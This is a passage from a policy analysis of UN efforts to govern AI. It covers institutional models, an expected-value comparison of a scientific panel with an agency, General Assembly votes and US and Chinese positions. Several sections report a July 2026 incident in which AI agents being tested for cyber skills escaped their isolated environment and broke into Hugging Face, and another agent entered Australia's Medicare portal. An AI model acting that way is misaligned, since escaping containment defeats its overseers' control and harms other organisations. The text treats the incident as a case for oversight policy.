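These lessons partly answer Canales and her co-authors, but the members wrote very little about failures. They said IAEA inspections work partly because of the threat of Security Council action, but did not mention that the Council did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. They praised the FATF's flexibility but did not discuss its lenience towards the United States.

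They also did not respond to the criticism of the IAEA's double role. Their list of an AI agency's possible functions includes both verifying compliance and promoting "peaceful uses of AI", which would give it the same two duties. One advantage of combining them is that states accepted nuclear inspection partly in return for nuclear technology. Governments could keep that exchange and avoid the conflict of interest by creating two separate bodies, one to verify compliance and one to provide AI technology only to states that the first had found compliant.

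The members' main objection to the nuclear comparison was that nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, while AI weapons will be neither. This is probably true of weapons a criminal makes by adapting an existing model, but much less true of training a frontier model, which at present takes a huge data centre. By their own rule, the members should have judged the comparison separately for each function. An inspectorate could be unable to prevent the misuse of small models and still be useful for checking large training runs.

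### Two other menus

The members could draw on published lists of possible institutions. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, proposed four: a Commission on Frontier AI to build scientific consensus, an Advanced AI Governance Organization to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a Frontier AI Collaborative to spread access to AI, and an AI Safety Project for joint research. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed existing proposals and sorted them into seven models. The table below compares the lists, using those seven models as rows.

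| Model in Maas and Villalobos | Ho and colleagues | Interim report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Commission | Function 1 | Scientific panel |
| Political consensus and norms | Governance Organization | Function 2 | Policy dialogue |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Governance Organization | Functions 2 and 3 | Standards exchange, data framework |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Governance Organization, possibly | Function 7 | None |
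| Stabilisation and emergency response | None | Function 6 | None |
| Joint research | AI Safety Project | Function 5, in part | Capacity network, in part |
| Distribution of benefits | Collaborative | Functions 4 and 5 | Capacity network, global fund |

The interim report covers all seven rows at least in part. The final report leaves two empty, both for jobs that were among the three the members had expected to take longest. The final report also has no equivalent of the AI Safety Project. The members wrote of a "distributed-CERN", but they meant a network to give more countries access to computing power, not a laboratory for safety research.

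Besides listing models, Ho and colleagues marked which of eight functions would serve each of four objectives. For harmonising regulation, they marked only setting standards and helping countries to apply them. For managing geopolitical risks, such as a race in which states neglect regulation to stay competitive, they marked only monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. None of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations would do either. A government worried mainly about a race would therefore find little in them to reduce it, though it might still value the panel for other reasons.

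Ho and colleagues also described possible problems with the models. They thought a scientific commission was worthwhile in most circumstances, but that one with broad political representation might fail to build consensus. They feared that a collaborative might spread dangerous technology along with the benefits. For a standards body, they thought a small group of like-minded countries could act faster but might then find it harder to get others to join.

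### Could existing agencies do the work?

Nabil, of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, an American think tank, sent his paper to the UN shortly before the Advisory Body first met. He argued that the UN should add AI work to its existing agencies. Autonomous weapons are a matter for arms control, facial recognition for human rights, and access to AI for development, and he thought a single agency would struggle with such different problems. He also objected that the four models in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* ignored these differences.

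He considered the nuclear model a poor fit partly because the main constraints on AI development are data, algorithms and expertise. Governments also disagree about which AI risks matter most, whereas they agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous. UN talks had made little progress even on autonomous weapons, a fairly well-defined problem.

The UN's own agencies reached a similar view. A working group of more than 40 UN bodies prepared the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024), partly to contribute to the Advisory Body's work. The white paper concluded that no single approach would suit every function, and that the UN should continue to work as a network. It suggested considering audits, inspections and certification, but warned that AI is more decentralised than aviation, shipping or nuclear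 energy. It also noted that states negotiate new international law slowly compared with the pace of AI.

These bodies would gain influence and perhaps money if governments gave AI work to existing agencies, so their support for a network is weak evidence that a network is best. But they know a great deal about their own fields. The World Health Organization is better placed than a new agency to judge a diagnostic tool, and ICAO is better placed to judge an AI system that helps fly a plane.

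The approach works less well for general-purpose systems. An AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers doesn't fall under health, aviation or farming. The UN's International Telecommunication Union could help write a standard for reporting the incident, but no existing UN agency has the job of inspecting the laboratory. Nabil was also arguing against an agency "without a specific mandate". An inspectorate that dealt only with the largest training runs would have a fairly specific one, and it would count chips, which are physical objects. Nabil accepted that some future safety risks might require a new UN institution.

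### A more complete method

The Advisory Body's rule can be turned into a usable method by asking six questions in order:

1. What function does someone need to perform?
2. What type of public good is it, if it is one at all?
3. Which parties must join for it to work?
4. What would anyone have to check?
5. Does an existing body already do it, or could one learn to?
6. What would it cost to start later?

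The table applies the last five questions to three functions.

| Question | Scientific assessment | Incident reporting | A halt to dangerous training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of good | Knowledge that everyone can use | Summed | Mutual restraint |
| Who must join | A few funders and capable scientists | The main developers and their governments | Every party able to do the training |
| What to check | The quality of the evidence | Whether companies report what they find | Chips, data centres and training runs |
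| Existing bodies | The UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report | A few national regulators | None |
| Cost of starting later | Worse-informed decisions | Repeated mistakes, and victims who don't know they are victims | Possibly a disaster that nobody can reverse |

Each column suggests a different institution. The UN can run a scientific panel with voluntary funding. Incident reporting needs national laws that compel companies to report, and then an international format so that regulators can compare the reports. A halt to training needs a verifiable agreement between the United States and China, whether or not the UN is involved.

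The third question is the easiest to get wrong at the UN, where people naturally judge success by counting members. An agency with 150 members would look like a success even if the United States and China had stayed out. Universal membership matters more for deciding which harms to prevent and who should share the benefits.

The sixth question would have changed the Advisory Body's reasoning most. The body estimated that verification would take three years to set up. If governments waited to start until a warning came two years before a disaster, the inspectors would be ready a year too late. Spending a year beforehand drafting the rules and testing the equipment could close that gap, and would cost far less than running an agency.

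### A panel or an agency?

How useful an institution would be is a separate question from how likely governments are to agree to it. Suppose a scientific panel would be worth 2 points to the world and has a 0.9 chance of agreement, while an agency would be worth 10 points but has only a 0.1 chance. Weighted by those chances, the panel scores 1.8 (2 × 0.9) and the agency scores 1.0 (10 × 0.1).

If governments could pursue only one of the two, they should choose the panel. But the agency would score higher than the panel if its chance of agreement rose above 0.18. The table shows the effects of some other changes, with the panel's score fixed at 1.8.

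| Situation | Agency's value | Chance of agreement | Agency's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Governments become keener | 10 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| New evidence shows that the danger is greater | 20 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| The agency goes ahead without the United States and China | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

In the third row, the agency becomes the better choice even though governments are no keener on it than before. The Advisory Body therefore couldn't decide on the basis of governments' lack of appetite alone. It also needed to estimate what the agency would be worth, which it never attempted. In the last row, leaving out the two leading countries makes agreement five times as likely but gains nothing, because the agency is then worth only a fifth as much.

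Governments could pursue both the panel and the agency. If the two did different work, and proposing one had no effect on the other, pursuing both would score 2.8. Advisers might worry that proposing an agency would make governments less willing to support the panel. With these numbers, proposing both would be worse than proposing the panel alone only if it cut the panel's chance from 0.9 to below 0.4.

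A panel could also make an agency more likely by persuading governments that the danger is real. If it raised the agency's chance from 0.1 to 0.15, the combined score would be 3.25. But the panel could make an agency less likely if governments used it as an excuse to put off harder decisions. If that halved the agency's chance to 0.05, the combined score would fall to 2.35, still above 1.8.

Nobody knows the real numbers, and a different guess could reverse the ranking. On most plausible guesses, though, recommending the panel in 2024 was right, because it was cheap and likely to succeed. Leaving the agency without even a draft design was harder to justify. The members did suggest that the panel commission research on when an agency might become necessary, which would have been a start.

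### Testing the triggers against 2026

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI expected its calculations to change if the risks became more acute. It suggested three developments that might justify reconsidering an agency:

- The prospect that someone will develop AI systems that nobody can control or contain.
- The deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state.
- Signs of "superintelligence", which the members did not see in the AI of 2024.

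An incident in July 2026 tested these triggers. OpenAI was evaluating the cybersecurity skills of many AI agents in an environment meant to isolate them. Some got out and worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later traced the attack to its own agents and moved to contain them.

The intrusion probably met the first trigger, which requires only the prospect of uncontainable systems. OpenAI regained control of the agents, so they were not strictly uncontainable, but they had defeated the containment at one of the best-resourced AI companies in the world. Earlier that month, the UN Panel had reported that nobody had a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. A government opposed to an agency could reply that one badly designed test does not prove that better containment would fail, and the trigger's wording allows that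 argument.

The second trigger was not met because OpenAI could identify the agents as its own. This depended on OpenAI having records and being willing to disclose what they showed. The same was true of the Medicare breach. If a developer kept poor records or preferred to stay silent, the victim of a similar incident might never find out who was responsible.

There is no agreed test for the third trigger. Skilled people already break into companies' computers, so the attack alone was not a sign of superintelligence. A large group of agents that can coordinate quickly may be very dangerous without being superintelligent, and none of the three triggers clearly covers it.

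Even if everyone had agreed that the first trigger had been met, no action would have followed automatically. The members left any decision to governments and did not propose who should judge whether a threshold had been crossed, what evidence would count or how soon anyone should respond. Yet they warned that waiting for a threat to emerge could make the response too late. If a far more dangerous swarm of agents appeared within a year, as Dario Amodei has said it could, an agency that took three years to build would be at least two years late.

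A more useful trigger would specify an observable event, who decides whether it has occurred, and what must follow. For example, governments could agree in advance that whenever an AI system leaves a developer's test environment and enters another organisation's computers without permission, the UN Panel will publish a brief on it within 90 days. The next Global Dialogue would then have to discuss whether to begin negotiating an agency. The Hugging Face intrusion would have met this condition without any argument about what "uncontainable" means. The trigger would still depend on someone disclosing the event, so it would work best alongside national laws requiring companies to report.

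An incident that triggers discussion of an agency doesn't prove that an agency is the best remedy. Applying the six questions to this incident suggests a narrower response. The function was containment, which is close to a weakest-link good, and the few companies running such tests had to improve. Both OpenAI and Hugging Face are American, so the US government could require stronger isolation and send inspectors without a treaty. The Medicare breach makes a better case for international action, because the victim was abroad. An international body could also check developers in China, which American inspectors could not do.

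The final report cites a precedent for the rule that inspectors might apply. In 1975 scientists agreed to limits on gene-splicing research that matched containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. They essentially ruled out an experiment if nobody could guarantee containment. A similar rule for AI would require much stronger isolation for agents practising cyberattacks than for agents writing poetry, and would forbid a test if its designers couldn't show that the agents would stay contained. The members mentioned the 1975 limits as background to a possible agency, but a national regulator could apply the same principle sooner.

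## What role will governments let the UN play?

So far governments have let the UN study AI, hold meetings about it and help poorer countries use it, but not set binding rules or inspect anyone. The Advisory Body left governments to decide whether the UN should ever do more, and since then they have found it harder to agree even on the small role the UN already has.

### From consensus to a split vote

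The General Assembly used to pass its AI resolutions without a vote. More than 120 states backed an American resolution in March 2024, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). A Chinese resolution that July had more than 140 co-sponsors, according to Mills' *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (2026). The Assembly also set up the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus, as recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

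| Date | Text or decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | No vote needed |
| July 2024 | Chinese resolution on helping developing countries with AI | No vote needed |
| August 2025 | Terms of the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue | No vote needed |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel's members | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstaining |
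| November 2026 | Russian draft supporting the Panel and the Dialogue, in committee | 79 for, 57 against, 42 abstaining |

The texts did not become much more demanding over this period. The United States voted against appointing the Panel's 40 scientists, although the appointments oblige no government to do anything, and called both the Panel and the Dialogue an overreach, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

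The American position changed with the administration. The United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against the 2025 resolution. The American delegation said the text risked leading to a global governance regime. The American position could change again, which is a reason for the UN to keep its AI bodies running without American support.

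### The Russian draft

On 24 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes every member state, voted on a Russian draft resolution whose title expressed support for the Panel and the Dialogue. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors, and Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) lists Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar among the states that voted for it. The draft affirmed the UN's central role in discussing civilian AI. According to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией*, it also called for wider access to the technology and warned against a monopoly by a few companies and states.

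Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, said Western states had voted against the draft because they wanted to put off important decisions (quoted in Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*). CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* says these states objected most to the parts on sharing technology and promoting development. Both accounts are Russian, and Russia has an interest in making the objections look selfish. America's allies had voted to appoint the Panel nine months earlier, so they probably did not oppose the Panel itself. They may have disliked the sponsors, or feared that a new text would reopen terms that had taken months to settle.

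Under the draft, human rights must be respected throughout the life of an AI system. North Korea endorsed that statement, which suggests that governments give up little by agreeing to such language.

The draft also failed to unite the developing countries it was meant to appeal to. Their main bloc, the Group of 77 and China, has more than 130 members. Even if every vote in favour came from the bloc, more than 50 of its members abstained, voted against the draft or stayed away.

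The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. An ordinary resolution passes if it gets more votes for than against, not counting abstentions, so the draft would pass if members voted the same way again. It would still be only a recommendation. Its main effect might be to harm the Panel, because the Panel began with everyone's consent and 57 governments would have opposed the resolution supporting it.

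### Washington and Beijing at the Security Council

France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a meeting on frontier AI on 23 September 2026. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. In the General Assembly that week, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, compared with five speeches four years earlier. The UN Panel had also just published a brief on AI agents that described the attack on Hugging Face, which had happened about ten weeks before the brief came out. That is quick for a UN body, and it probably helped that OpenAI and outside evaluators had published their own findings in August.

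The company heads who spoke asked for fairly modest things. Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring what frontier AI can do, and fast systems for reporting incidents. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Dario Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to evaluate frontier systems. Most governments have already renounced biological weapons, and choosing a common way to measure AI is mostly a coordination problem, but checking compliance would be hard.

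Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", and that each country's representatives should write its own rules (News' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026)). He had said much the same in February at an AI summit in New Delhi (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

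The American objection to giving the UN authority over AI has a decent argument behind it. Americans can vote out legislators who write a bad AI law, but they have no such power over the General Assembly, and many of its member governments were never elected. In February an American diplomat said that the United States would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, the Associated Press reported. However, the Panel and the Dialogue have no authority over American companies, so the objection is to what they might become.

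Kratsios also said, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He meant that the UN should help countries build their own expertise by sharing good practice, though the same point would also be a good reason to support a scientific panel. His advice is sensible but slow to carry out, and national expertise does not fully protect a country from harm that comes from abroad. Even if Australia had had excellent AI laws and experts in June 2026, an OpenAI agent in an American test could still have entered its Medicare portal.

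The United States accepts some cooperation. In June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but open to working with partners on security threats (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026). On 29 September, six days after the Council met, Donald Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, but nobody can enforce these promises in court. The Brussels Times describes the agreement as mainly self-regulation. If the audits are good, they will also protect people in other countries, but those countries have no say in them.

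Beliefs about the danger may explain part of the American position. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* notes that Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation" in an earlier speech to the Council. A government that thinks the risk of disaster is very small has little use for an institution meant to bring about a mutual slowdown. The accord suggests that Washington has since become somewhat more worried. But the accord may also make further steps less likely, because officials can say that the companies are already dealing with the problem.

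China argued that countries should work together more. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" through monopoly. According to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, he meant the United States.

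China's voting record matches these words. It voted to appoint the Panel and supported the Russian draft. But China gives up very little by supporting the UN. None of these texts binds a Chinese company, and a debate about access to AI puts pressure on the United States to relax its chip controls. Letting foreign inspectors into its data centres would be much stronger evidence of its support, but neither China nor the United States has agreed to do so.

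### Many calls for cooperation

Western governments other than the United States mostly want the UN to have a role, but they disagree about what it should be. When the Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue, Denmark, speaking for the European Union, praised the Panel's scientific independence and the inclusion of people from outside government. At the Assembly in September 2026, Britain suggested global principles, Germany suggested mandatory testing and incident reporting, and Austria wanted an agreement on autonomous weapons. Singapore proposed a framework convention and Türkiye proposed a UN convention, according to Regroup Playbook.

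The declaration led by Finland and Norway attracted the most governments. It had 22 signatories at its launch and 32 by November, plus the European Commission, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The signatories want AI to stay under "human direction, oversight and control". They also want to build on what the UN already has while considering whether it needs a new AI institution, so they cautiously support a larger UN role.

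France has its own text, the Paris Call for AI Security. Emmanuel Macron said in November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, and that companies should have to accept its principles to get access to markets (dpa-AFX). He could pursue that requirement through a coalition of willing countries, without the UN.

These governments broadly agree that somebody should test frontier models and report serious incidents. Part of their difficulty is coordination, because each call has a different host, text and list of signatories. A company that wanted to comply with all of them would not know which definition of an incident to use. Merging the lists would be easier than persuading the United States to join one, but the hosts would have to give up some credit.

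### Access as well as safety

Many developing countries worry at least as much about being left without AI as about being harmed by it. When the Assembly set up the Panel and the Dialogue, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations but had not given up its main demands, which included help building capacity and a real say in decisions.

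Mills quotes Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, as saying that researchers and developers in all of Africa have fewer than 1,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train and run AI. António Guterres wants a global fund to start with about $3 billion. That would buy about 100,000 advanced chips at $30,000 each, with nothing left for electricity, buildings or staff. No donor had promised the money by the end of November.

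The same countries are poorly protected. Gill cited a World Bank report that counted 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. There are about 25 low-income countries, so most have no team to call if an AI agent gets into a ministry's computers.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in November that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in her country, and that her government needs a switch to turn off the AI systems it buys, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. Paying for the damage is the standard remedy for an externality, but Barbados would need a court that could make an American company pay. The switch, which would be a condition of sale, would help with a faulty product but not with an agent that comes in from outside, as the one in Australia did.

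Wider access to powerful AI systems can reduce safety by giving more people the chance to misuse them, but in other cases access and safety go together. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN Panel, said that models do much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, so a test in English may miss failures that matter in Lagos or Bridgetown. Hugging Face's Clément Delangue told the Security Council that his company had defended itself in July with a Chinese model because the model had fewer restrictions than similar American ones. A country with access to only one supplier's models might not have had that option.

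### What the first Global Dialogue produced

These countries could raise such concerns at the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations (2026) reports that organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand and that the programme covered opportunities, unequal access, safety and human rights. The Dialogue was set up for governments to discuss cooperation and share good practice, not to negotiate rules.

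Its most concrete results were announcements by Guterres. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists a child safety pledge, a network for building AI skills, the global fund and an initiative on AI's environmental effects. 5Rights' *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit* reports that Guterres also called for independent safety tests before AI systems reach children. Child safety is a good subject for the UN, since no government gains a strategic advantage from the sale of unsafe chatbots to children.

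The results seem modest compared with the roadmap that the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed in January. The roadmap's first annex would be a common framework for testing frontier models, with shared categories of risk and thresholds for disclosure. None of Guterres's initiatives would create such a framework. That was probably too much to expect from a new forum's first two days, but the proposal remains a reasonable standard for judging the second session.

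Attendance was the Dialogue's clearest success. Guterres said that 111 of the countries taking part had never been involved in an AI debate. He probably meant debates outside the UN, because all UN members could take part in the Assembly's resolutions of 2024. If so, the Dialogue reached most of the countries that other initiatives had left out.

### Bridgetown's call for a risk framework

On 23 November, Guterres and Mottley hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados. Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The framework would combine safety tests, standards, transparency, independent checks on advanced models, and reports of serious incidents across borders.

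Gill said before the summit that the framework would be a structure on which countries could build their own safety systems, with enough in common to compare results, and that it would not be a treaty or a regulation. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres wanted comparable assessments and common terms without a single model for everyone.

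Most of this, except the oversight, is a coordination good, which the UN can supply to whoever wants it. If independent experts reviewed how well national regulators tested AI, much as auditors review national aviation regulators, governments would have to agree to let them in. If the experts reviewed the developers themselves, the framework would need the consent of the United States and China, and neither had publicly promised to join.

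The summit's final text was a political appeal with no firm funding, which was unsurprising because the organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome. A worse sign came the next day in New York, when the Second Committee split over the Russian draft, which praised two existing bodies. Governments that can't agree on such a text will find it difficult to write a risk framework in a year.

### What universal membership is worth

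The best argument for the UN is that nearly every country is already a member. In 2024 the Advisory Body looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. It found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states, most of them developing countries, belonged to none of the seven.

This count somewhat overstates how isolated those countries were. It measured only formal endorsement and left out purely regional efforts, and one of the seven initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers that few countries could have joined. Even so, a country that belongs to no group has no regular way to find out what the others are planning or to object.

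The UN's universal membership is most useful for warning victims. An AI agent from an American or Chinese laboratory could get into computers in any country. If each of the other 191 UN members wanted a notification agreement with both the United States and China, and those two wanted one with each other, governments would have to negotiate 383 agreements. Neither the United States nor China would give priority to a small country such as Barbados. A single UN format for notifications, with a list of people to call, could achieve most of what those agreements would.

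The UN can also do useful things without either power's help. Gill told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that risks arise wherever anyone uses AI without adequate safeguards, not only in a few frontier laboratories. For example, a hospital in Ghana that buys a diagnostic system needs someone who can test it on local patients. The UN-backed network for building AI skills has 27 centres in five regions and could spread such expertise without a Security Council vote.

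### Slow, short of money and easy to ignore

Consensus at the UN takes time. Governments committed to a scientific panel and a dialogue in September 2024, agreed on the terms 11 months later, and got a first report after 21 months. The Bletchley summit, with about 30 nations, produced an interim scientific report in a little over six months. UN-hosted talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and in November 2026 governments extended them to 2028. That pace may be tolerable if a danger from AI builds up over a decade, but it is too slow for one that could happen next year.

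A majority vote in the General Assembly would be quicker but not binding, and the United States and China can each veto anything stronger in the Security Council. Money is also short, since the Panel depends partly on donations and the global fund has no donors yet.

The most serious objection to a UN role is that the UN has little power over the companies and the two states, the United States and China, that could cause the worst harm. HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* dismisses international regulation of AI as little more than a pipe dream while those two states compete for the lead. That is fair for binding limits on training, at least for now, but too pessimistic about other kinds of cooperation. Countries can share a definition of an AI incident, or train people to respond to one, even while the United States and China compete.

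Military AI is another limit on the UN's role. Russia wants the UN at the centre of discussions about civilian AI, but its ambassador said he saw no need for further restrictions on military AI. The United States also voted against the 2025 resolution on military AI. The Panel and the Dialogue can't take up the subject because both are limited to civilian AI.

### Rivals to the UN, or helpers?

Governments have several other places to work on AI. Some do what the UN can't, while others compete with it for attention and money.

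| Forum | Who takes part | What it offers | Probable effect on the UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China talks | Two states | A channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue | Complements it on restraint |
| AI summits | Governments and companies the host invites | Declarations, research and networks | Complements it, but competes for attention |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories, led by China | Technology and development | Could displace it on access |
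| Finland–Norway declaration | 32 states and the European Commission | Shared demands for testing and reporting | Supports it |
| White House accord | The US government and six companies | Voluntary controls and audits | Washington's preferred substitute for global rules |

The talks between the United States and China matter most, because a halt to frontier training would need both countries. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that before Trump met Xi Jinping in September, officials had discussed a notification system for AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

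An incident channel between the two governments could stop one from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other. This would benefit everyone, and the two governments can do it faster on their own. But the channel would not have helped Australia, which isn't part of it, and the Medicare breach might not have been serious enough to report anyway. A UN notification system could cover other countries and smaller incidents, though the two powers would have less reason to help build one if they treated their own channel as sufficient.

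The AI summits have a good record of starting projects. The Bletchley summit led to the International AI Safety Report, on which the UN Panel has drawn heavily. The summits can also move quickly because the host chooses the guests and the subject, but the next host can choose a different subject. They don't overcome American reluctance either, as the United States and Britain both refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025.

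China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026. Mills says that most of its 29 signatories are poorer countries, and that it emphasises technology sharing and development over safety and rights. He also claims that China's bloc is drawing in lower-income countries faster than the UN's institutions can reach them, but those countries all belong to the UN already. The real competition is over who provides chips, models and training. If China delivers them and the UN's fund remains empty, poorer countries will pay more attention to China's organisation, including when it writes standards.

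The United States is making a similar offer. CSIS describes an American policy of exporting AI systems along with the country's standards and ways of governing them. Other countries might gain from the competition by bargaining with both sides. They could also end up with two sets of safety tests that nobody can compare. Fu Cong named this as a danger of dividing the technology into camps. Common UN definitions would reduce that problem even if the United States and China kept their own suppliers and rules.

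### A new Secretary-General and the meetings of 2027

The risk framework now depends heavily on the next Secretary-General, who succeeds Guterres on 1 January 2027. Governments had not chosen a successor by late November 2026. Guterres said he would advise the new Secretary-General to make AI safety a priority.

Hickok and her colleagues think the choice of Guterres's successor is critical for AI governance. Without Guterres, the UN would probably have done less about AI. But the General Assembly can only appoint a candidate the Security Council recommends, and each permanent member can veto the recommendation. A candidate who promised a powerful AI agency would risk an American veto, so the winner is likely to have been vaguer about AI.

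The second Global Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027, and Switzerland plans to host the next AI summit in Geneva the same year. Britain will lead the G20 in 2027, and its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that it would put AI at the centre of its presidency (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)). The G20 includes both the United States and China and is small enough for serious bargaining, though most of the 118 countries are outside it.

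Guterres's deadline for the risk framework is in November 2027. To have any chance of meeting it, governments would need to agree at the May session on what the framework covers and who will draft it. They could begin by defining a serious incident and choosing a contact in each country to receive reports. Both steps would still be useful if governments never agreed on the oversight.
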